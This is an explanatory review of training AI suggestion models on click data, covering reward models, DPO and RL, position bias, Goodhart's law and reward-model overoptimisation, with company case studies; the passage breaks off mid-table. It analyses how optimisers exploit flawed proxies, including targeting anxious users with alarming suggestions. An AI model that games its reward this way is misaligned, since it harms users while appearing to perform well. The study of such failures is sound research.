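# Training suggestion models on clicks and other engagement signals: effects on relevance and safety

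## What suggestion models do and how clicks become a training signal

A suggestion model is a generative language model that writes short options for a person to accept or ignore, such as follow-up questions under a chatbot's answer, completions in a search box, or the next lines of code in an editor. Companies that run these models often train them on engagement signals, which are recorded user actions that the companies treat as signs of approval. The most common signal is the click, and the usual measure of success is the click-through rate (CTR), the number of clicks divided by the number of times suggestions appeared on screen. Designers want suggestions that fit the user's task, lead to useful results and do no harm. Clicks are a proxy for that goal, a measurable quantity that engineers optimise in its place.

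*ToolRec* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical exchange on Xiaobu, the assistant on phones made by the Chinese company OPPO, which has over 150 million monthly users. Someone had dropped a phone in water and asked for help. The assistant replied with troubleshooting steps, and a few suggested follow-ups appeared underneath. The user clicked "Help me clean the speaker", which starts the phone's built-in routine for ejecting water.

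A log records little of this. *From Prompting to Alignment* (Min, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes the log entries at the search company Baidu. Each contains the prompt (the user's question, the assistant's answer and earlier queries in the session) and the list of suggestions, with the one the user clicked, if any, marked 1 and the rest marked 0. For the wet phone, the entry would hold the question, the answer, and the suggestions, with a 1 next to the speaker. It would not show why the user chose that option, whether the water came out, or which other suggestions the model had written and a later filter had dropped. Luo and colleagues read the click as support for their view that the tool was more practical than generic advice. That is plausible, but the user clicked before the tool ran, so the click is evidence only of what the user hoped for.

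### From stored queries to generated ones

Older systems kept a finite pool of queries that earlier users had typed and suggested the ones that best matched the current situation. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2025), who built the suggestion system for ByteDance's assistant Cici, write in *From Clicks to Preference* that such a pool contains nothing new and has few useful suggestions for rare questions or new products with no history. Some systems combine past queries with generated ones. One baseline in *Unifying Ranking and Generation in Query Auto-Completion via Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a paper from Apple, takes completions from query logs and uses a generative model to fill the remaining slots.

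People can check a finite pool of suggestions in advance. *Adobe Summit Concierge Evaluation with Human in the Loop* (2025) describes a conference assistant whose builders had a language model draft follow-up questions, reviewed them, and stored only those the assistant could answer accurately. When a model writes suggestions on the spot, any of them may be new, so every safety check has to run on live output, and there is little time for it. *InitGen* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model for Xiaobu's opening screen has to produce its entire set of suggestions within 180 milliseconds.

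Factual grounding also gets harder. *Query Suggestion for Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Dynamic In-Context Learning* (Spaeh, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways a question can fail when an assistant answers by calling tools and databases. The assistant may have no workflow for the question, as when a user asks about orders and it has no access to order data. It may also have the workflow but lack the knowledge, as when a question names the year 2042 and the database returns nothing. The language model has no advance information about what the data contain, so it can easily write a fluent suggestion that fails in either way. The user finds out after clicking, and a log that contains only clicks records the failed suggestion as a success.

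### The training pipeline

Most deployments start with a general-purpose language model and a written prompt. *Generative Query Suggestion via Intent Coverage and Query-Level Credit Assignment* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) includes a shortened version of the prompt for an assistant run by Alibaba's Qwen unit. It asks for three to five diverse questions of at most 20 characters and gives examples such as "What GPUs for training models?". The production interface displays three suggestions. ByteDance used a prompted model only to show users suggestions and collect the first click logs.

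Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. Engineers collect contexts in which someone clicked and train the model to imitate the clicked text. For a context $x$ and a suggestion made of tokens (word fragments) $y_1, \dots, y_T$, training minimises

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}),$$

which makes that text more probable in that context. The method has a ceiling. It learns nothing from the suggestions that users passed over, and Yin and colleagues add that a click often marks an option that was merely sufficient. A model that copies such choices has no means of improving on them.

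To get past imitation, engineers train a second model to score suggestions. One kind is a click predictor, which estimates the probability $p$ that a user will click a given suggestion. With $b = 1$ for a click and $b = 0$ otherwise, its training loss is

$$L_{\text{click}} = -[\,b \log p + (1-b)\log(1-p)\,],$$

which punishes confident mistakes most. Min and colleagues used small networks of the BERT family for this, arguing that a large language model brings no benefit on data so plentiful and so noisy. If clicks on different suggestions are independent, the chance that a list gets at least one click is $1 - \prod_k (1 - p_k)$. Three suggestions with probabilities of 5%, 4% and 3% give the list about 11.5%. Three near-copies of one attractive question would score just as well under this formula, unless the predictor itself marks repeats down.

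The other kind of scorer learns from pairs of suggestions shown together, one clicked and one ignored. It gives each suggestion a score $r$ and is trained to score the clicked one higher. The estimated probability that users prefer the clicked suggestion is $\sigma(r_{\text{clicked}} - r_{\text{ignored}})$, where $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Yin and colleagues favour pairs because a click predictor tends to learn which conversations attract clicks, but the useful comparison is between suggestions in the same conversation. Either kind of scorer can serve as a reward model, a model whose scores guide the generator's training.

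Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is one way to do the steering. It takes a preferred output $y_w$ and a rejected output $y_l$ for the same context and minimises

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right),$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference copy, usually the SFT model, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the reference holds the new model back. The preferred output becomes more likely relative to the reference and the rejected one less likely. Baidu built its pairs by letting the click predictor choose lists with high and low predicted CTR. Live logs rarely supply pairs directly, because one person in one situation sees one list. For that reason both OPPO teams used a related method, Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO),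 which needs only single outputs with a label of good or bad.

In reinforcement learning (RL) the generator writes its own suggestions during training, receives a reward for each, and shifts towards whatever earned more than its other attempts. Liu and colleagues sampled eight lists per context in this way. The usual objective is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\!\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

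The second term, the KL penalty, penalizes the trained model for moving away from the reference model. Suppose the trained model gives some list ten times the probability that the reference model gave it. The natural logarithm of 10 is about 2.3, so with $\beta = 0.1$ the penalty lowers that list's reward by 0.23. This helps because the reward model is most reliable on text like that in its training logs, and its scores become less reliable as the generator moves further from that text.

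The last step is an A/B test, in which the company randomly assigns users to different versions and compares their behaviour. Liu and colleagues tested five versions for a week, with the existing production model keeping 80% of the traffic. The winning model then goes live and generates the suggestions that appear in the next round of logs. Baidu retrains its system periodically. OPPO trains its opening-screen model only on a rolling window of recent data, partly because old feedback reflects outdated interests and earlier versions of the product.

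### Defects of click data

Users tend to interact with items at the top of a list more than with lower ones, regardless of relevance. *A Study of Position Bias in Digital Library Recommender Systems* (Collins, Tkaczyk and colleagues, 2018) calls this position bias. Across ten million article recommendations, some in shuffled order, the study found a strong relationship between an item's rank and whether users clicked it.

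*An Eye-tracking Study of User Interactions with Query Auto Completion* (Hofmann, Mitra and colleagues, 2014) reports a small laboratory experiment on search completions in which 25 people were each given 14 search tasks. The suggestions appeared in the search engine's own order for about half of the tasks and in random order for the rest. Participants chose the top suggestion in 16.3% of cases under the engine's order and 16.9% under the random order, and none of them noticed a difference between the conditions. They also visited about 17% more result pages per task when the order was random, which hints that they had accepted worse queries, but the evidence for this is weak (p = 0.04 among more than a dozen comparisons). Sanderson, Thomas and Trippas (2026) found that searchers' eyes still favour the top left of the results page, even when it places AI-generated content above the links.

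A model trained on such logs without correcting for position will treat whatever was shown first as good. Baidu's engineers gave the click predictor each suggestion's position as an input so that it could separate the effect of rank from the effect of wording, and its predictions generally improved. ByteDance's team kept only the cases in which the user skipped the first suggestion and clicked a later one, then paired the clicked suggestion with an earlier one labeled as rejected. This filter is sensible, but it also discards every case in which the first suggestion was clearly the best.

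Clicks can also be very sparse. On Xiaobu's opening screen, the CTR was 0.95% before the InitGen model and 1.61% after it. Shi and colleagues warn against treating non-clicks as rejections, because the user may have skipped a suggestion due to its position or an attractive neighbour. Suggestions that the filters removed get no feedback at all, whatever their quality. They therefore label the whole generated set, good if the user clicked anything and bad otherwise. This avoids false precision about single suggestions, but weak suggestions are also labelled good whenever a neighbour gets the click.

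Two models from the same company use different rules for non-clicks from people who seldom click. InitGen gives extra weight to all feedback from groups with low click-through rates, including non-clicks, so that heavy users do not dominate training. ToolRec gives less weight to non-clicks from such users, on the grounds that they probably had little intention of clicking anything. Both models beat their baselines in live tests, but they serve different products and no test has compared the two rules directly, so it remains unclear which is right.

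Clicks are also noisy. The same person may click a suggestion one day and ignore it the next. Yin and colleagues used a pairwise reward model to predict which of two suggestions a user had clicked. A version with 8 billion parameters was right 66.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Quadrupling the size raised this only to 67.3%, which suggests that much of the remaining error comes from the clicks themselves. Some of the noise comes from curiosity. Clicking takes almost no effort and happens before the answer appears, so an intriguing question can collect clicks from people who gain nothing from the reply. In a log of clicks alone, these people look the same as satisfied ones. Min and colleagues note that some systems also record how long users stay, how far they scroll and whether they buy, but the team trained on clicks because they are the most widely available signal.

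### Relevance, diversity and safety

Relevance is how well a suggestion fits what the user is trying to do. Baidu's human raters grade it on three levels, and the top grade requires a suggestion to match the topic and intent of the user's query and add something to it. ByteDance counts how many of the three suggestions in a list are useful. Companies use such counts, or side-by-side comparisons, to compute a "good, same, bad" score, which is roughly the new model's wins minus its losses. For larger samples, they often use another language model as the judge.

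Diversity is how much the suggestions shown together differ in meaning, and measuring it by word overlap alone can mislead. Liu and colleagues give the example of "How to learn Python" and "Python tutorials", which share few words but express the same intent. They measured diversity both by word overlap (Self-BLEU, where lower is better) and by the share of the user's plausible intents that the list covers, as judged by three annotators. When they removed the reward for covering different intents, word overlap improved slightly, from 0.0470 to 0.0461, but intent coverage fell from 0.91 to 0.71.

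Safety has at least two meanings in this literature, and a good score on one is no evidence about the other. It can refer to the content of the suggestions. The Apple paper's unsafe rate is the share of typed prefixes for which an automatic checker flags at least one suggestion in the list. *Personalized Query Auto-Completion for Long and Short-Term Interests with Adaptive Detoxification Generation* (2025) instead used human ratings during a live test, with pornographic and misleading completions among the categories, and reported that its method cut bad completions of all kinds by 0.81 percentage points. It does not report the starting rate, so readers cannot tell how large the reduction is in relative terms. Safety can also refer to withholding suggestions. ByteDance tested its models on 200 conversations that human labellers had marked as unsafe, where the correct behaviour was to offer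 none.

Grounding is closely related to safety but is measured separately. The Apple paper counts how often a list contains a completion for which the search catalogue returns no acceptable result. ByteDance's raters reject suggestions that contain false information or ask for something the assistant cannot do, such as making a video.

### Offline scores and live results

Developers can compute all of these measures on stored conversations before any user sees the new model. These offline scores are quick to compute and can cover qualities that clicks do not capture, but the judge is often closely related to the training reward. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their language-model judge applies the same family of rules as their training reward, so they base their main conclusions on live CTR and human comparisons. The problem is worse for predicted CTR when the predictor has also guided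 the training.

A live test measures what users actually click rather than what they are predicted to click. In the ToolRec trial of April 2026, which gave each version 5% of traffic, CTR rose from 0.3095 for the untuned model to 0.3198 for a trained version, a relative gain of 3.32%, and total clicks rose by 4.74%. Luo and colleagues also had a language model judge the relevance of 1,000 logged recommendations from each version. The relevant share fell from 97.1% to 95.7%, which they attribute to training that rewards user preference over strict fidelity to the conversation. With samples of this size, a drop of 1.4 percentage points is just within ordinary sampling error. The two other trained versions also scored below the untuned model, but all three comparisons use the same baseline sample, so together they are weaker evidence than three independent comparisons would be.

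Random assignment lets an A/B test show that the new model caused the extra clicks, but those clicks don't show that users got more done. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own A/B test. They describe CTR as an engagement proxy and call for future work to add measures of satisfaction and task completion.

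## Why maximising predicted clicks can lower quality

A model trained to maximise predicted clicks can fail to make useful and safe suggestions for three reasons. People click on things they would not choose on reflection (the interest gap). Predicted clicks differ from the clicks users make (the prediction gap). Average results can be good even when a few people are seriously harmed (the averaging gap). These gaps exist before training starts, but training widens them because it favours suggestions with high scores, and a suggestion may score high only because it is enticing or because the predictor has overrated it.

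This is a case of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Many proxies stay useful under optimisation, so the law is too strong if taken literally. Most of the theory is about which proxies stay useful and for how long.

### A worked example

Suppose each candidate suggestion has a value $V$, which is how much it would help the user, and an attraction $A$, which is how much it attracts clicks for unrelated reasons, such as a teasing phrase. $V$ and $A$ are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The click score is $U = V + A$, and the predictor estimates it perfectly. The system writes 16 candidates and shows the one with the highest $U$.

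The largest of 16 standard normal draws averages about 1.77. The standard deviation of $U$ is $\sqrt{2}$, so the highest of 16 scores averages about 2.5. Value and attraction contribute equally to the variation in $U$, so half of that score, about 1.25, is value. Choosing by $V$ directly would give an average value of about 1.77. Selecting by clicks therefore achieves about 70% of the possible gain in value, but a designer who read $U$ as value would think the gain was twice its real size.

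Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula for independent normal variables. With both means at zero it is

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid U = u] = u \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V) + \mathrm{Var}(A)}.$$

If the standard deviation of attraction is 2 instead of 1, the highest-scoring of 16 has an expected score of 3.9, and value makes up only a fifth of that, or 0.79.

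So far attraction has been harmless. Suppose instead that it lowers the user's welfare by $c$ times $A$, for instance by wasting time. In the original example, welfare then changes by $1.25(1-c)$ compared with a random choice. At $c = 0.5$ the user gains 0.62, at $c = 1$ the gain is zero, and at $c = 1.5$ the user loses 0.62. The click score rises by 2.5 in each case. Choosing from 1,000 candidates instead of 16 raises the expected value from 1.25 to about 2.3 and changes welfare by $2.3(1-c)$, so searching more candidates magnifies the gain or the loss.

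Selecting on $U$ can lower value, $V$, if attractive suggestions tend to be less useful. It raises $V$ only if $U$ and $V$ have a positive covariance, which here equals $1 + \rho\sigma_A$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between value and attraction and $\sigma_A$ is the standard deviation of attraction. With $\sigma_A = 2$ and $\rho = -0.6$, the covariance is $-0.2$, and the most clickable candidate is on average less useful than one picked at random.

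### What the KL penalty protects

The usual RL objective, reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from a reference model, has an exact solution. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, use it as an idealised form of RL. In the notation used here it is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right),$$

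where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each output keeps its reference probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward. Take two suggestions that are equally likely under the reference model and differ in reward by 0.3. With $\beta = 0.1$ the better-scoring one becomes about 20 times as likely as the other. With $\beta = 1$ it becomes only 1.35 times as likely.

In the worked example, with $U$ as the reward, the averages of $V$ and $A$ both rise by $1/\beta$ under this formula, at a KL divergence of $1/\beta^2$. Welfare therefore changes by $(1-c)\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$. The penalty controls how far the model moves, but value and attraction rise by equal amounts whatever its size. If $c$ is above 1, the best penalty is so large that the model does not change at all.

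The penalty guards well against text that the reference model would almost never write, but much less well against fluent teasers it already produces. A reference model trained with SFT on clicked suggestions has learned some of these teasers from the logs.

### Errors in the click predictor

Even a predictor that is right on average will overrate the suggestions it selects. Suppose 16 suggestions all have a true click probability of 5%, and the predictor's errors have a standard deviation of one percentage point. The top suggestion will have a predicted rate of about 6.8% and a real rate of 5%. In *Calibration Matters*, Fan, Si and Zhang (2022) call this problem maximization bias and describe it in online advertising, where it affects what advertisers pay. Baidu also found a gap between predicted and live gains, which the next section examines.

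Gao and colleagues measured what happens when the search continues. Human labels were too expensive to collect in the numbers they needed, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the team trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised language models against the proxies, either by RL or by picking the best of $n$ answers, and scored the results with the gold model. The gold score first rose and later fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. They call this overoptimisation. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold scores fit

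$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d),$$

where the constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the method and the proxy. Under the best-of-$n$ formula, the gold score peaks at $d = a/(2b)$ and is back at its starting level at twice that distance. The team settled on this formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$. That is better evidence than a curve fitted afterwards.

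Independent, normally distributed error cannot explain the fall, because a higher score always means higher expected value in the formula for $\mathbb{E}[V \mid U]$. Gao and colleagues mainly blame distribution shift, the growing difference between the generator's text and the proxy's training data. In their example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, but past some point more length adds nothing. Similarly, a click predictor could learn that questions naming a product attract clicks, and keep rewarding product names when every suggestion contains one.

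In the same experiments, adding a KL penalty did not change the gold score at a given distance from the starting model, so in effect the penalty only stopped training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this could depend on the training settings.

These experiments cover only the prediction gap, because the gold model defines what is good. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup excludes any mismatch between the labels and what people really want. For a click predictor, the corresponding gold standard is a real click, so a suggestion model could avoid this kind of overoptimisation entirely and still produce clickbait.

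Later work found the same curve in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined DPO and related methods, which train no separate reward model. It measured quality with GPT-4's comparisons and found that the RL formula also fits these methods well. Correcting for answer length did not remove the problem and may have made it worse. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the reward came from written grading criteria. In the medical experiment, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around training step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score rose to 72%. In the science experiment, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that reward models that reason before scoring do better than answer-only versions on validation tests, but this advantage shrinks and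 often reverses once a generator trains against them. A predictor's accuracy on stored logs is therefore weak evidence of how well it will work as a reward.

More data helps, but slowly. Aouad and colleagues repeated the gold-model experiment with a 70-billion-parameter judge, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score that they could reach grew roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies the data by 500 and $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 1.4. In their mathematical model the gain in true reward is at most

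$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}},$$

where $K$ is the allowed KL divergence, $\sigma$ is the spread of true rewards and $p$ is the share of possible responses that suit a given prompt. On this account the allowed divergence should grow with the logarithm of the data. Less wastes some of the possible gain, and more risks overoptimisation.

The pattern held with enough random noise added to change about a third of the labels. This is mildly reassuring for click logs, which are also noisy. However, the effects of curiosity and screen position, unlike random noise, do not average out over many examples. A larger log makes a predictor better at forecasting clicks, including those people regret.

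Retraining has the same limit. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the same total movement into $k$ rounds, with a fresh reward model each time, raises the final gold score by $b\,d \log k$, assuming the constants stay the same from round to round. Each further round adds less, which agrees with the survey's account of diminishing gains. New logs show which overrated suggestions users ignored, so they help close the prediction gap, but they don't correct for suggestions that people click and then find useless.

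### Rare but extreme errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines whether a KL penalty can guarantee good results when the reward contains errors. It models the proxy reward as the true value plus an error. The answer depends largely on how quickly extreme errors become rare. If the error has a heavy tail, as financial returns do, the probability of extreme errors falls more slowly than any exponential curve.

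If the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model, some policy provably achieves an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from that model. Such a policy raises the total probability of outputs scoring above a high threshold $t$ to $c/t$, for a constant $c$. These outputs add at least about $c$ to the average reward, however large $t$ is. The KL divergence shrinks towards zero as $t$ grows, because extreme scores were already common enough under the reference model. If the true value to users is light-tailed, a policy this close to the reference model can hardly improve it, however high the reward.

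By contrast, Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors are light-tailed and independent of value, the expected value of the best policy grows without limit as the penalty relaxes, provided value has no upper bound. Their counterexample shows that this can fail without independence. Suppose value is standard normal and the predictor is exact except for middling suggestions, with values between $-1$ and 1, where its errors have a standard deviation of 2. The predictor is unbiased at every level of value, but the highest scores come almost entirely from middling suggestions with large positive errors, so the expected value of the selected suggestions falls back to zero as the threshold rises.

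Kwa and colleagues also tested two open reward models for heavy tails. On text generated by a language model, the rewards from a 7-billion-parameter model looked approximately normal. They then searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. Producing the highest-scoring sequence 1% of the time would have required about 13 nats of KL divergence (a nat is the unit when using natural logarithms) and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. That is more divergence than Gao and colleagues' best-of-60,000 sampling used. The search was not exhaustive, but it found no sign of the catastrophic case. Since light-tailed, independent errors should not cause overoptimisation, Kwa and colleagues suspect that the falling curves that Gao and colleagues reported in 2022 came from errors that depended on value.

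Other theoretical work also finds that the tail matters. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the tail of the discrepancy between goal and measure determines whether further optimisation is useless (the weak form of the law) or harmful (the strong form). *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption that goal and discrepancy are independent, and reports that dependence does not change the nature of the effect when both are light-tailed. This seems to conflict with the counterexample, perhaps because the papers define the effect differently. The counterexample still shows that light tails alone do not guarantee more value.

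A predicted click probability lies between 0 and 1, so it cannot produce the catastrophic case. Rewards with no upper limit, such as time spent or the number of further messages, lack this protection. With $\beta = 0.1$, the exact solution can raise the odds of one suggestion over another by a factor of at most $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, which still allows the model to strongly favour clickbait.

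### Goals left out of the reward

Quality can also fall when the predictor makes no mistakes. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a designer who cares about several attributes but rewards only some of them. In the paper's example, a content recommender has four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four. Attention and screen space are limited, so the sum of the attributes' squares cannot exceed 100. The reward covers only revenue and engagement quality.

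In an illustrative example, a system starts with 2 units each of revenue and engagement quality, which are rewarded, and about 6.8 units each of diversity and well-being, which are not. The total is 17.6. As the optimiser shifts resources towards the rewarded pair, the total rises to 20, when all four are at 5, then falls to 14.1 as diversity and well-being approach zero. Early A/B tests would show real improvement, but because the reward increases throughout, it would not indicate when the improvement ended.

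The theorem shows more generally that a fixed reward that omits at least one attribute eventually pushes utility below any chosen level. This requires that every attribute matters, that resources are limited, that pushing the world too far in any direction becomes impossible or undesirable, that an omitted attribute can fall low enough, and that the optimiser doesn't stop early. Suggestion models meet some of these conditions. Their resources are limited, for example, because a list with three places can't hold both three versions of the most clickable question and a more varied set. But companies usually stop training well short of the extreme, so the theorem is better read as a warning that utility can fall than as a forecast of how far it will.

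### Impulse and considered preference

To explain the interest gap, we need to know why people click on things they do not want. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, use the example of a bowl of crisps at a party. A guest empties the bowl while wishing it were out of reach, and a well-meaning host concludes that the guest would like a refill. Like the host, the platform in their model has no profit motive. It aims to make users happy but can observe only how much they consume.

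In the model each user has an impulsive side and a reflective side. After each item, the impulsive side continues automatically with probability $p$, which Kleinberg and colleagues call moreishness. Otherwise the reflective side decides. It stays interested after each item with probability $q$, gets an average value $v$ from each item while interested, and gives up $W$ in other activities for every item consumed. Expected consumption $T$ and expected net benefit $S$ are

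$$T = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad S = \frac{v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p},$$

as long as $S$ is not negative. If it would be, the user stays away. The model assumes that items are independent draws from a fixed distribution and that users can estimate in advance what a visit is worth to them.

With $v = 3$, $W = 1$ and $q = 0.5$, greater moreishness has these effects:

| Moreishness $p$ | Items consumed $T$ | Net benefit $S$ |
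|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| above 0.8 | 0 (user stays away) | 0 |

A company that followed engagement alone would see steady progress until the user quit. It could not recognise the problem early, because consumption can rise by the same amount whether the benefit falls or rises. If $p$ goes from 0 to 0.5, consumption rises from 2 to 3 and the benefit falls from 4 to 3. Consumption also rises from 2 to 3 if $p$ stays at 0 and $q$ goes from 0.5 to two thirds, but the benefit then rises to 6.

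Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the most engaging content is not the most beneficial, it must either be more moreish (harder to stop consuming) than the most beneficial content, or hold users' interest for longer while giving less value per item. An example of the second case is a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have done. This case is especially relevant to assistants, since a user may click a follow-up question only because the first answer was incomplete.

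Rewarding a step towards a goal can also produce bad results when the user's preferences don't conflict. In the main example of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), reaching the final goal gives the agent a large reward but then keeps it in an ordinary state for a long time. If the proxy gives even a small reward for an intermediate step, the policy with the highest average reward stays at that step and never reaches the goal. A click on a follow-up question is also an intermediate step, and a user can keep clicking for as long as the task remains unfinished.

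The closest field evidence on the interest gap comes from a study of social media. Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States in February 2023 for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023). They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person, and they also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants rated all the tweets in random order, including on whether they wanted to see tweets like that one on Twitter.

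Twitter's own experiments had found that its engagement-based ranking increased time on the platform, but readers liked the tweets it selected only slightly better overall than the chronological selection, by 0.06 standard deviations (p = 0.022). They rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the political tweets in the chronological selection (p = 0.005). The tweets it selected also expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (by 0.24).

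Ranking by stated preferences also has problems. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the same tweets by what participants said they wanted, anger and partisanship fell, but mostly because tweets from the other political side disappeared. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and the study covered a single point in time, so it does not show long-term effects. Tweets also differ from suggested questions, which are short and usually serve a task. The study is good evidence that engagement and stated preference can diverge in a live product, but it is little evidence of how far they diverge in a chat assistant. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, compared the feeds of 715 US users of X (formerly Twitter) with the values that the users said they held. They attribute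 the mismatch to tensions within engagement itself.

### Why rare harms barely move the average

Suppose users click on 5% of suggestion lists, and a new model upsets one user in 1,000 so badly that they never click. If each user sees one list, the click-through rate falls from 5% to 4.995%. In an A/B test with a million users per version, the standard error of the difference is about 0.03 percentage points, six times the size of the change. Detecting the change reliably would take more than 150 million users per version.

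Under the reward used in training, a change that brings in two extra clicks per 1,000 users but harms one of those users is also a net gain, even if the harmed user's click is lost. The harm outweighs the gain only if the designers measure harm separately and give it a much larger weight than a click.

Harmed users may also click more. If the one user in 1,000 is anxious and clicks alarming health questions 20% of the time instead of 5%, the average CTR rises by 0.015 percentage points. An analyst would not notice such a small rise, but a generator can still learn from it because it writes a separate list for every conversation. If a conversation reveals that the user is anxious, training can favour alarming questions there without changing other users' lists. Experiments with simulated users, covered in a later section, found this kind of targeting.

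### When the theory predicts no conflict

In the worked example, clicks are a sound target whenever $c$ is below 1, because optimising for them further keeps raising value, though less efficiently than optimising for value directly. Kwa and colleagues' result for light-tailed, independent errors is consistent with this.

Mild optimisation is usually safe even with a flawed proxy. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold score rose before it fell. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that small improvements in an incomplete reward raise true utility if the reward covers the attributes that currently matter most and the optimiser does not waste resources. As those attributes improve, others become more important, so designers have to revise the reward from time to time.

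Engagement can also be a close measure of value to users. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximising engagement gives users nearly the best result when no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value per item. Suggestions for routine tasks may nearly meet these conditions. For example, someone with a wet phone who clicks on a speaker-cleaning tool probably wants to clean the speaker.

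Clicks alone don't show whether a product meets these conditions, so Kleinberg and colleagues suggest also surveying people after a session about how worthwhile it was and comparing their answers with how much they consumed. In their model, reported benefit eventually rises with session length if reflective interest outlasts impulse ($q > p$) and eventually falls if impulse lasts longer.

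## Baidu: query suggestions trained on a click predictor

Baidu trained suggestion models to raise predicted clicks, then measured how much of the predicted gain appeared with real users. Min and colleagues named their system GQR (generative query recommendation). Later in 2025, *CTR-Guided Generative Query Suggestion in Conversational Search* (Min, Huang and colleagues) described a successor, GQS, which adds a reward for diversity and a method for keeping the click predictor accurate as the generator changes.

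GQR covers three tasks in Baidu's assistant. The assistant shows three follow-up questions under an answer, offers about eight short snippets, such as "shorter" or "more elegant", for refining a creative-writing request, and places a single suggested query in the search box. ERNIE Speed, a Baidu language model with 21 billion parameters, generates the suggestions for all three. The team first fine-tuned it on about 500 human-annotated examples. Its prompt also includes queries that other users typed next after similar searches.

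### From click logs to training pairs

The team trained the click predictor on 14 days of logs from the fine-tuned model. GQR's predictor takes as input the user's query, the earlier suggestions in the list and the suggestion being scored. It does not receive the assistant's answer, so its score cannot account for whether the answer already covers the suggestion. The GQS predictor's input includes the answer, a summary of the conversation and the user's profile.

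Given a random clicked suggestion and a random ignored one, the best GQR predictors ranked the clicked one higher 76% of the time on the first task, 78% on the second and 71% on the third. Min and colleagues also compared average predicted CTR with actual CTR on stored logs and found differences below 0.001. But they had first rescaled the predictions to match the overall actual average, so this check could not show whether the predictors generally overestimated CTR.

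If users can click several suggestions, the reward for a whole list is the probability of at least one click, $1 - \prod_k (1 - p_k)$. If they can click only one, it is the sum of the $p_k$. At low click rates the two rewards are nearly equal.

GQR uses beam search to find lists with high rewards. The generator writes several candidates for the first position, the predictor scores them, and the search keeps the best few. The search then extends these lists one position at a time in the same way, keeping the partial lists with the highest rewards, until the lists are full. The generator also writes complete lists at random, and those with the lowest rewards become candidates for the rejected list in each training pair. DPO then trains the generator to prefer the high-reward list.

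The improved generator writes the lists for the next round. Training stops when the average predicted CTR on 10,000 held-out queries no longer rises by more than a set threshold. This rule saves computation but does little to prevent overoptimisation, because it depends only on predicted clicks.

### Raw clicks against predicted clicks

Min and colleagues compared this method with training directly on recorded clicks. The table gives gains in CTR over the initial fine-tuned model. All figures are predicted except those in the last column, which come from a seven-day A/B test.

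| Task | SFT on clicked lists | DPO on raw clicks | DPO on predicted clicks, one round | DPO on predicted clicks, several rounds | Same model, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
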